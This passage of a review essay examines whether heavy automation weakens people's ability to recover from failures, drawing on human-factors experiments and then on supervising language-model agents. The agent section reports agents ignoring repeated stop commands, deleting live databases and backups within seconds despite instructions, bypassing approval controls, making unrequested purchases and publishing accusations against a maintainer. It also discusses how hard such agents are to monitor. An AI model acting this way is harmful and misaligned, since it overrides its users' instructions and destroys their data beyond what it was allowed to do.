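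Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such people had taken in. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped essential checks. The other five had made all of them, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

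Four people is a tiny sample, but the same trouble was rare among the 77 students who caught the error, only four of whom failed to recall all the essential readings. Looking at information without taking it in is harder to detect than skipping checks, because a log of what people opened makes them appear careful. Requiring people to open the evidence before they approve something also won't always make them absorb it.

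Seeing the aid fail early made students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. Half the students were given one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only two of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. In the groups that worked for the full two hours, students who had seen the early failure made 97% of the essential checks, compared with 92% for the others. Trust in the aid gradually rose again among the students who had seen it fail early, as it continued to give correct diagnoses, but they kept checking.

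Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference isn't significant, so it doesn't show that a long run of success makes people more careful. But it also gives no sign that complacency built up over those two hours, as it should have if every success made people more complacent. Whether students had ever seen the aid get something wrong did matter.

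An alarm always sounded in the Berlin experiments, so they can't show how often people miss a fault that the machine doesn't flag. The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because students had to catch conflicts that the automation missed, and those with the more automated version were slower to resolve them.

### Skill that fades, or never forms

If Bainbridge was right that unused skills fade, people should get worse at the tasks the machine has taken over and keep the skills they still practise.

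The first Berlin experiment fits that prediction, because only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs failed to improve at controlling the oxygen level by hand. All three groups kept checking diagnoses, and none became worse at making them. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding in Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, where people had trouble taking over mainly from aids that carried out actions.

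It isn't clear, though, that anyone's skill had faded. The students were beginners who had learned the task the day before. Over the two hours, those with the most automated aid got less practice than the others, which could account for most of the gap between them. The students were more like newcomers to an automatic plant, who Bainbridge suspected might never acquire the skill, than like experienced operators. Someone with 20 years of experience has much more skill to lose and may lose it slowly.

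Manzey and colleagues warn that their weak result may underestimate the loss of skill, because in real work it develops over months and years. But ordinary training and occasional manual work may be enough to prevent most of that loss. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which is true.

### Minutes and months

The explanations differ in how quickly the damage builds up, and so in when recovery should suffer and who should suffer most.

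| Proposed cause | Builds up over | Recovery should suffer most when | Who should suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not having made the choice | Minutes | Repairing the failure requires knowing why the machine acted as it did | People who approve decisions without working through the reasons |
| Attention elsewhere | Minutes | The failure is sudden and leaves no time to catch up | Anyone with other work to do, however skilled |
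| Accepting wrong advice | A single decision | The machine keeps working and its error is hard to check | People who have never seen it fail, or who face unfamiliar conditions |
| Lack of practice | Months or years | The person has to do by hand what the machine normally does | Veterans who have stopped practising and newcomers who never learned |

These predictions suggest ways to tell the causes apart. One test is to give people ten minutes to see what the system is doing before they take over, much as Bainbridge's operators did when they came in before their shift. If they struggle because their attention was elsewhere, they should then recover almost as well as people who had been doing the task all along, but if they have lost the skill, the ten minutes should make little difference. Regular practice by hand should help mainly if the problem is lost skill, because it doesn't tell a pilot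 what the autopilot did in the last minute.

Neither remedy does much for people who accept wrong advice, because they don't know they need to take over. The second Berlin experiment suggests that it may help to let them see the machine fail before it matters. But that could also make them check more than the machine's error rate warrants, which takes time.

The difference in timing also affects how well the experiments can test the lumberjack effect. Lapses of attention, poor awareness and misplaced trust can appear within a few hours in a laboratory, so a weak result there is some evidence that these problems are small in the conditions tested. It provides almost no evidence about people who have worked with a machine for years. If skill loss is a large part of the problem, the existing experiments could underestimate the effect for the people who have used the automation longest.

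## Does the effect appear among trained professionals in realistic systems?

Professional operators know their systems far better than the students in most lumberjack experiments, and they train for breakdowns. They might therefore recover easily from failures that a student couldn't handle, unless their skills have faded. Few studies have tested professionals at different degrees of automation in realistic conditions. The best-known study, of nuclear control-room crews, found none of the predicted harm to performance.

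### The control-room experiment

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which imitates a whole nuclear plant. The paper appeared online in 2019, but *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also by Jamieson and Skraaning, traces its data to a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. That experiment was one of four Halden studies that they reanalysed.

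The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief valves. Eight three-person crews each completed four scenarios, one following the procedure manually and three using progressively more automated versions of the system.

Each scenario began with about 30 minutes of testing, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve had closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The correct response was to shut a separate block valve. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall, during which the stuck valve could make the temperature fall too fast and let coolant escape. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again and gave the crew the same problem a third time. The experimenters changed the faulty valve and the disturbance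 from one scenario to the next, and randomly assigned the scenarios to the four degrees of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning compared response times, task performance and workload. They also asked the operators how well they had cooperated with the automation and how far out of the loop they had felt. They measured situation awareness with a questionnaire after each scenario, in which operators rated how important each of eight plant readings had been. Their score depended on how often they agreed with plant experts who had judged the same readings in advance.

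More automation did not significantly change response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning call the rise in awareness large because a straight-line trend across the four conditions accounts for 30% of the variation in scores (p = .01). Their test for any difference among the four conditions was borderline (F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = .05) and corresponds to about 11% of the variation, or (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63). The 63 fits 22 operators measured four times each (21 × 3 = 63), which suggests the test counted each operator separately. But three people who share a control room see the same events and talk to one another, so their answers aren't independent. Counting them separately probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

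### What failed

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, first because the failure was in a plant valve and not in the procedure system. They argued that to test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters should have taken the procedure system away or made it err, for example by suggesting a wrong step. As long as the system keeps working, more automation might well help crews manage plant faults better.

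Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the next step in the procedure required conditions that the relief system no longer met. They count this as a failure of the automation because the crew lost its help, and they have since proposed a wider classification of automation failures that includes such cases. Mica Endsley, who has defended the lumberjack effect against them, agrees with them on this point because many real automation failures are of this kind.

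Their answer is reasonable but limited. A procedure that halts halfway is a loss of service, and it gives the crew a strong hint that something is wrong. This is much easier to notice than a procedure system that reports an open valve as closed, so the experiment can't show how professionals respond when the automation takes a wrong action.

Jamieson and Skraaning have also classified the result in two ways. In a table published in 2018, they listed the experiment's null result for task performance under routine performance and left the column for return-to-manual performance blank. In the 2020 paper, they classified the same result as failure performance and stated that they had no measure of routine performance. Wickens and his co-authors have a point, because handling a plant fault with the help of a procedure system could count as either routine or failure performance.

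Endsley raises a different problem: a valve stuck open in all four scenarios, so the crews can hardly have been surprised after the first. The first failure should show the effect most clearly, but with eight crews and four conditions in random order, only about two crews would have met their first stuck valve under each degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews hadn't simply learned the answer, since some never discovered the block valve and others used it at different points or had to work it out again. That shows the problem stayed difficult, but the crews may still have expected a valve to stick.

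### What the operators knew and felt

The dispute over situation awareness is about what the questionnaire measured. Wickens and his co-authors point out that an operator can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They suspect the questionnaire partly tested general knowledge of the plant, whereas recovery depends on knowing the current readings.

General knowledge can't easily explain the trend, though, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation and should have known about as much about the plant each time. The timing of the questionnaire is a more serious weakness. Endsley notes that operators answered at the end, so their answers may reflect what they had worked out by then rather than what they understood when the valve stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the valve caused trouble throughout the scenario and that experienced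 operators keep updating their understanding of events.

They also explain that the questionnaire grew out of earlier work at Halden, where researchers tracked operators' eyes to see whether they looked at the important parts of the display. In two experiments, the eye-tracking scores correlated with an established awareness test at about .5 in size, but scoring them by hand took too long. The questionnaire was meant to capture the same thing more quickly. This origin makes it more plausible as a measure, but the correlations support the eye-tracking scores, and the questionnaire would need evidence of its own.

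In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to Wickens and his co-authors, Jamieson and Skraaning object to a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted very indirect measures of awareness. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure any better. The experiment is weak evidence that automation improved awareness and no evidence that automation reduced it.

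The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect much better. With more automation, they felt further out of the loop and thought they had cooperated less well with the system. The degree of automation accounted for 20% of the variation in the first rating and 41% in the second. Wickens and his co-authors think these ratings deserved more weight because the questions came closest to what the lumberjack effect is about. The psychologist Shayne Loft agrees, arguing that experts can often tell when a sudden increase in demands would be more than they could manage.

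Jamieson and Skraaning think the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system, or told the experimenters what they seemed to want to hear. The ratings could also be an early sign of trouble, if crews felt less in control and made up for it by working harder. But in that case, their workload should have risen with automation, and it didn't detectably change. A designer should take the complaints seriously, but they aren't evidence that the crews performed worse.

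### Eight crews

Wickens and his co-authors also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in performance. An experiment in which eight crews each try two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change between conditions is larger than the standard deviation of that change across crews. The experiment could therefore miss a slowdown from automation that would matter in a real plant.

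Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that their tests of response time and task performance may have been somewhat weak, so they reran them with data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The degree of automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is their best answer to any of the objections. It makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

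Loft recommends using Bayes factors in such cases. A p-value above .05 can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data are ten times as probable without an effect as with one. If the factor is close to 1, the experiment provides almost no evidence either way. Loft would like researchers to calculate Bayes factors for the control-room data and the earlier experiments with professionals.

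Jamieson and Skraaning see the appeal of calculating how probable the data are if the effect exists, but they worry about the assumptions, because researchers must first specify how large the effect is likely to be. A researcher who expects large effects will treat a null result as strong evidence against the lumberjack effect, while one who expects small effects will barely change their view. We can't tell from the 2014 meta-analysis which expectation is right, because it reported no effect sizes.

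### The missing routine measure

The last objection is correct, because Jamieson and Skraaning didn't measure routine performance. They can still say that the predicted loss didn't appear, but they can't show that the more automated versions helped the crews in the first place. If those versions didn't help, there was no reason to expect a larger loss when the automation failed.

Another of the reanalysed studies partly fills this gap. It compared three degrees of procedure automation at a French simulator in 2002. Participants worked more efficiently with the automated procedures when nothing went wrong (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p = .014), and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, the test's degrees of freedom fit an experiment with only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they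 were free to ignore the procedure system. The original report called for more sensitive measures.

The other two Halden studies are weaker tests. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers searched the records for moments when an operator had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. Plant experts then examined these cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance losses were absent. But the study had no condition with less automation for comparison.

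The remaining study, from 1998, casts doubt on the idea of a degree of automation. Three experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting using the number of automatic devices, how long each was active, and how often operators took over from them manually. Different formulas gave different orders, none matched the experts' order, and almost any classification was possible. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem by building versions of a system that differ only in degree of automation. In a working plant, the amount of automation changes with the situation, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the task.

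### Other people than students

Jamieson and Skraaning use several experiments, including the control-room experiment, to argue that the lumberjack effect disappears outside the laboratory. The table lists these experiments, with tau on the same scale as in the 2014 meta-analysis. A dash means there is no value for that outcome.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
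|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Military personnel | 0 | – | 0 |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel new to the task | −.816 | – | 0 |
| French simulator (2002) | Mostly engineers | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Control room (2002) | Licensed nuclear crews | – | 0 | +1 |

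None of these experiments shows a loss in performance when automation fails, but only three of the six have a value for it. Endsley went back to the original results and found that some of the effects recorded as zero had come close to statistical significance. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which had only three people in each condition, those with the most automation did worse (p = .07). In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, 20 controllers did better with an aid when it worked (p = .01) but tended to do worse than by hand when it was unreliable (p = .14).

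Such trends are a reason to run larger experiments, but they don't confirm the effect, because Endsley picked them out after the results were known. The controllers' results compare an aid with no aid, so they can't show what happens as an aid takes over more of the work.

The result from Calhoun and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the lumberjack effect, because more automation made people slower at the task it was meant to speed up. Participants planned routes for one or three simulated uncrewed aircraft, at three degrees of automation. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) explains that routing took longest with high automation because people spent time checking an aid they knew to be imperfect. They weren't complacent, and their checking used up the time the aid should have saved. However, the experiment had only six participants and was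 partly a trial run of the simulator. It still shows that automation may not improve routine performance if people have to check everything it produces.

In later experiments at the same laboratory, participants divided tasks among several aircraft and then changed the routes. They did both jobs faster when the two had a similar degree of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun think that people lost track of which parts the machine was handling. Someone who works with several automated tools may therefore do badly with one of them because of how the others are set up, which the lumberjack effect does not account for.

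### Probabilities and accidents

Endsley thinks a few contrary experiments can't refute the lumberjack effect because it is a claim about probabilities. More automation makes people more likely to lose track of what is happening and to recover badly when the automation fails, but the outcome also depends on the task, the display, their training and their other work. Endsley thinks the control-room crews had little other work competing for their attention and may have had a clear display. Jamieson and Skraaning disagree about the workload, because the crews had to deal with a growing number of problems at once. They add that the effect's supporters state it as a general prediction, without these conditions.

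Both sides are partly right. An effect can be real on average and absent in some settings, just as smoking causes cancer in only some smokers. But unless researchers specify where the exceptions will occur, no experiment can count against the claim. The hypothesis would be easier to test and more useful to designers if it predicted that more automation makes people worse at handling failures only when they have other work and an unclear display.

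Endsley also argues that professionals do lose track of automation. In a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, Endsley judged that 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. Confusion about what the automation was doing appeared in 27%. These cases show that the problem isn't limited to students, but they can't show that more automation makes failures worse, because the list leaves out flights on which pilots recovered and accidents that happened to pilots with less automation.

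Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers have no reliable evidence of the full trade-off among professionals. But they go too far when they say that the lumberjack effect "has little to offer designers", because their experiment could have missed a modest effect and did not test the most dangerous kind of failure.

### Models built on the effect

Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens instead built the effect into software that predicts how people will perform with a new design. They developed three such tools with funding from NASA and checked each one against data.

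Five raters used one tool to score three flight management systems, the computers that pilots use to plan and fly a route. The scores put the systems in the order that experts had expected. This only checks the tool against expert opinion, because nobody measured how pilots handled a failure.

The evidence is much better for another tool, which predicts how people will supervise a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. In an experiment, 36 trained participants steered a simulated arm by hand, followed a recommended path on a display, or let an autopilot steer. More automation improved the steering and lowered workload, but people became worse at noticing and handling failures in which the arm left its proper path. This is the full trade-off, and it involves automation that keeps running while taking a wrong action. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens,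 2021) features this experiment and one other.

The tool explains the loss by how often people look at the display that would reveal the error. They look less when the arm moves smoothly and when they don't expect the autopilot to fail. Its predictions had a correlation of .97 with the results across the three conditions, but with only three points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. The experiment is more convincing than the match with the model. But Jamieson and Skraaning cite it as an example of research using a task that students can learn in a few hours, so it doesn't show what professionals would do.

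The third tool predicts how people cope with sudden failures on long space missions. Participants worked with the robotic arm while looking after the life-support simulation that the Berlin group had used. Whenever something broke, an aid gave them a diagnosis and repair instructions, until once it gave none. Across four conditions, the tool's predictions correlated .99 with the time people took to detect faults and .88 with the time they took to repair them. The results show that the tool could predict the effects of workload and of losing an aid. But the experimenters varied how automated the arm was, while the aid that failed was always the same, so the results don't show whether people recover worse after losing a more powerful aid.

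### Rarer failures and experienced users

Newer laboratory experiments haven't settled the matter either. The large air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues found the predicted effect. A smaller experiment from 2022, a master's project on controlling uncrewed vehicles, did not. It tested three degrees of automation, which worked for one group and failed for another. If the lumberjack effect holds, the performance gap between the groups should widen as the degree of automation increases. Performance varied with both the degree of automation and its reliability, but the gap did not change significantly.

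Loft, who works on simulated air traffic and submarine tasks, thinks most of these experiments, including his own, misrepresent how professionals encounter failures. Experimenters usually make the automation fail several times in one session, and people get better at catching failures after the first one. In modern workplaces, failures may be so rare that operators face each one as if it were their first. This difference probably makes recovery look too easy in the experiments.

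Experimenters also usually make the automation fail at random, which has the opposite effect. Participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. Loft has observed that in aviation and defence, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced users learn which ones cause trouble. A pilot who knows that a system does badly in icing conditions can watch it more closely then and leave it alone otherwise. Students in a two-hour experiment can't develop that judgement, so their results may exaggerate how badly an experienced user would do with the same machine.

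## Is supervising a language-model agent like the work that was studied?

An agent's supervisor, like an operator in the experiments, is responsible for work that a machine is doing. Most other conditions differ. The supervisor often has time to work out what went wrong, can restore an earlier version of the work, and can ask the agent to fix its mistake. These advantages should weaken the lumberjack effect. But agents can act faster than anyone can follow, and some of their errors leave no visible sign, which should strengthen the effect.

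An agent deleting a company's data supports the lumberjack effect only if the supervisor did worse than they would have with a less automated tool. In the table, "stronger" therefore means a wider gap after a failure between people who had more automation and people who had less.

| Condition | Typical experiment | Agent supervisor | Likely change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person do the task by hand? | Yes, after training | Sometimes | Disappears for people who never could |
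| Does the process keep running during recovery? | Yes | Mainly in live systems | Weaker for work that stands still |
| Can the person undo the machine's actions? | Seldom | Often, if they notice in time | Weaker |
| How fast do actions follow one another? | Slowly enough to follow | Often too fast to follow | Stronger |
| How many machines does one person oversee? | Usually one | One or several | Stronger with several |
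| How often does the machine fail? | Often several times in a session | Small failures often, serious ones rarely | Weaker for familiar failures, stronger for rare ones |
| Can the machine repair its own error? | No | Often | Weaker once someone has noticed the error |

### Who can take over

Participants in the experiments had usually learned the task first, so they could fall back on doing it by hand. People who supervise agents range from developers who could have fixed a bug themselves to people who can't program and ask an agent to build them a website. If the website breaks, the people who can't program can't fix it, but they couldn't have fixed it with an assistant that only explained the code either. Their return-to-manual performance starts near zero, so more automation can't lower it much. The agent may still expose them to more harm, because without it they would have had no website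 to break.

Many supervisors fall in between. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer knows what good software looks like but may not recognise an error peculiar to that language. This problem arises because the agent makes it easy to take on work the developer was never equipped to check, not because the developer's skills have faded.

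### Time to think and the chance to undo

A pilot has to work out what the autopilot has done while the aircraft keeps flying, but a half-finished program on a laptop stays as the agent left it, so a developer can spend an hour reading it before changing anything. That extra time should make up for lapses of attention, though not for lost skill, so the lumberjack effect should be weaker for the developer than for the pilot.

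The advantage disappears when the agent keeps going. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. She had noticed the failure and knew what she wanted, so poor awareness doesn't explain the loss.

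Version control software keeps earlier copies of code, which makes many mistakes easy to undo. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses public bug reports to reconstruct 30 cases in which a coding agent, or the controls on it, behaved differently than the user expected. In one case, an agent deleted a branch of code that the developer had set rules to protect, and the developer restored it from a copy on a server. Other actions destroy the means of undoing them. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

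Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it. Another user in Yan's collection had safety rules for a folder, but the agent edited the files in a way that never loaded those rules. It wrote an invisible character into a text file. The user noticed only days later, after the damaged file had gone into the backups, so restoring from backup brought the damage back.

### Nine seconds

The most striking example of speed in Wang and colleagues' collection comes from PocketOS. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing routine work on a test system when it used a credential issued for managing web domains. The credential also allowed it to delete live data, though nothing indicated this. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and all the backups of its storage volumes.

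The students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment took 20 to 30 seconds on average to order a repair, and they had an alarm. Even an attentive supervisor would have had almost no chance of reading, understanding and stopping the agent's command in nine seconds. A less automated tool would have displayed the command and waited for a person to run it, which might have saved the database. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern, but the usual explanations don't account for it, because the outcome would have been much the same if the supervisor's skill and attention had been perfect.

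Even reading what agents have done can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh argue that following agents while they work is harder still, because the agents' plans change and the supervisor has to interpret each change before the next action.

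### Several agents, and how often they fail

Most of the experiments gave people one automated system and perhaps a side task, whereas a supervisor can start several agents and move between them. If people recover poorly from failures because their attention is elsewhere, each extra agent should make recovery worse. The supervisor may also mix up what different agents have done, much as Ruff and Calhoun thought their participants lost track of which parts of a job the machine was handling.

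Frequent failures should weaken the effect, because people learn to check, as students in the second Berlin experiment did after one early error. Agent users see many errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, and 14 to 17 people judged each kind. Fifteen of 17 had encountered an agent that deferred to their opinion against the evidence. But only five of 17 had encountered one that bypassed a security control, and only one of 14 had encountered one that exposed private information.

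The users also rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, so someone used to catching small, obvious errors can still be unprepared for a serious one. The serious kinds may be more common than these answers suggest, since users couldn't report failures they had missed.

Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. The reliable agent can still be safer. Suppose one agent errs on ten tasks in 100 and its supervisor misses 30% of the errors, so three get through. If a better agent errs on one task in 100 and its supervisor misses 60% of the errors, an average of 0.6 get through. The better agent's work is safer unless each error its supervisor misses does about five times as much harm as one missed from the first agent.

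### Agents that repair their own mistakes

When the automation in the experiments broke down, people had to manage without it, but an agent's supervisor can often describe the problem and have the agent fix it. This may be the most important difference, because recovery then doesn't require the skill to do the work by hand. The supervisor still has to notice the problem and judge whether the repair worked.

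Repairs can also add to the damage. In one of Yan's cases, a user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped, then tried to reverse the edits with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any. In another case, an agent tried to move some folders and deleted the originals when the move failed. The user lost five project folders and had no backup. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

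### What counts as a failure?

The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that researchers have defined automation failure both too narrowly and too broadly.

On the narrow view, automation has failed only if the fault lies in the automation itself. Wickens and colleagues took this view when they objected that a stuck plant valve was not a failure of the procedure system. On the broad view, which Wickens has taken elsewhere, any behaviour that the user didn't expect counts as a failure. The narrow view leaves out accidents in which automation works as designed but receives false information, as when a faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 Max led the plane's software to push the nose down. The broad view includes too much because, as one critic pointed out, a student pilot's misunderstanding of the autopilot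 doesn't show that the autopilot failed.

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification between these extremes, and incidents with agents fit it fairly well. In an elementary failure, a part of the automation breaks or contains an error. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, listed a developer's 14 rules against dangerous commands as active but didn't enforce them. In a systemic failure, the problem comes from how the automation works with the systems around it. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it skip a required approval by two people. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In an interaction breakdown, the user can't tell what the automation is doing or what its controls cover, as happened to the user whose folder rules never loaded. A separate group covers slips and misconceptions by people and organisations, such as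 giving an agent an ambiguous instruction.

The replies differed on how to sort failures and whether sorting them would help. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed four classes based on how people and automation interact. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought human-factors specialists should concentrate on what the display shows people, including when the automation works as designed but the result is unsafe.

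Yan's cases support Mumaw's emphasis. In 17 of the 30, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it, so more reliable controls would have done little to help. Only three cases involved the failure of a control that the user had understood correctly.

The most important objection for predicting recovery came from Mica Endsley, who argued that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different categories of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they are now testing how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. Such tests are overdue, because when Kanaan and Donmez applied the classification to experiments in their own field, driving automation, they found only two with a systemic failure.

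The narrow view is also hard to apply to agents. An autopilot set to hold 10,000 feet has failed if it doesn't hold 10,000 feet. Someone who asks an agent to "tidy up this project" has specified very little, and Passi and Singh point out that such users delegate discretion as well as action. Whether the agent failed then depends partly on what the user meant. Mittal and colleagues accept this and define failure as a departure from what the user expected. Their list of failures therefore includes excessive flattery, which is irritating but leaves the user nothing to recover from.

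### Four failures a supervisor may face

Sorting failures by what a supervisor can see and what they had reason to watch for helps predict how well the supervisor will cope.

**Loss of service** occurs when the agent stops or keeps running without making progress. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,623 accounts of failure from Reddit posts, and the largest category, at 15%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Supervisors can restart the agent, try another or do the task themselves. This failure most closely matches the breakdowns behind the 2014 return-to-manual result, but with an agent the user often loses only time and money.

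A **visible wrong action** is a mistake by the agent that the supervisor can see. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The outcome of such a failure depends mainly on whether anyone has time to stop the agent and whether the data still exist elsewhere. The supervisor's understanding of the work also matters, but mostly for repairing the damage.

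A **silent defect** is a flaw in a result that looks right and passes whatever checks the supervisor uses. For example, an agent made by Lovable, whose product builds websites from plain-language requests, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

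Passi and Singh describe a subtler case from a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and was marked correct. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

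An agent may do something outside its task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. After a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected another agent's code, the agent published an article accusing him of discrimination. Supervisors may not see such actions and have little reason to watch for them. An aid in the life-support experiments could misdiagnose a fault, but it couldn't act outside its task, for example by ordering spare parts. Situation awareness measures mostly test how well a supervisor knows the task, and a supervisor can know the task well without knowing everything the agent has access to.

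### Why incidents can't give failure rates

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 kinds and coded whether a person had taken part in each step (453 incidents) or the agent had taken the lead (242). In 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and the agent had taken the lead in 54 of those. These counts don't establish that autonomy makes failures harder to stop, and Wang and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions about frequency from such counts.

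The public record can't give a failure rate for agents, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without incident or how many failures went unnoticed or unpublished. The record is most likely to miss silent defects, the failures most relevant to the lumberjack effect, because they are harder to notice. Suppose deleted databases and silent defects were equally common, but people noticed 90% of the deletions and 10% of the defects. If they published the same share of each, the record would contain nine deletions for every silent defect.

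Public complaints are not a reliable guide even to which kinds of failure are more common than others. Mittal and colleagues compared how often each kind appeared on Reddit with how many of their participants had experienced it, and found essentially no relationship (a rank correlation of .03, where 1 would mean the same order). Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, yet none of the 73 participants mentioned it when asked to recall a failure they had experienced.

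Other problems come from how researchers select incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in the two databases they used. The incidents with more autonomous agents are also mostly recent, so comparing them with the others partly compares new products with old ones. The collection also goes well beyond language-model agents. Its main example of a person who gradually stopped supervising is a Tesla driver who died in 2016. He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

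Yan reports that no user noticed a problem before the agent's action began, and that 16 of the 30 noticed only after damage had occurred. The first finding follows largely from how Yan selected cases. Yan looked for cases in which an agent's action, or a change in its controls, had real consequences. A user who saw that a proposed command was wrong and refused it would have had little to report.

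Incidents still show what can happen. One case is enough to prove that an agent can delete a database and its backups faster than a person can react.

### The case that the effect carries over

Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why people should get worse at overseeing agents after long use. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. People start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice at judging it. These reasons closely resemble the proposed causes of the lumberjack effect.

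Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that autopilots don't pose, since an autopilot doesn't change when its pilot stops paying attention. Developers train many language models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries and simplified plans, training may produce more of them, which would make careful checking even harder. The argument is plausible, but they present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't shown that it happens in a deployed agent.

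Passi and Singh focus more on the design of agents than on the decline of their users. An agent turns a goal into a plan and a plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. To step in effectively, people need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Passi and Singh say the products they observed mostly offer ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, and give users much less help understanding what the agent has done. Reviewing every action isn't a solution either, because it removes much of the agent's value.

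These two arguments aren't independent, since Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. Neither paper compares people who supervise more automated tools with people who supervise less automated ones. The laboratory study shows that auditing an agent's work can be hard even for scientists who are trying to do it, but it doesn't show that working with agents has made them worse at auditing.

### The case against

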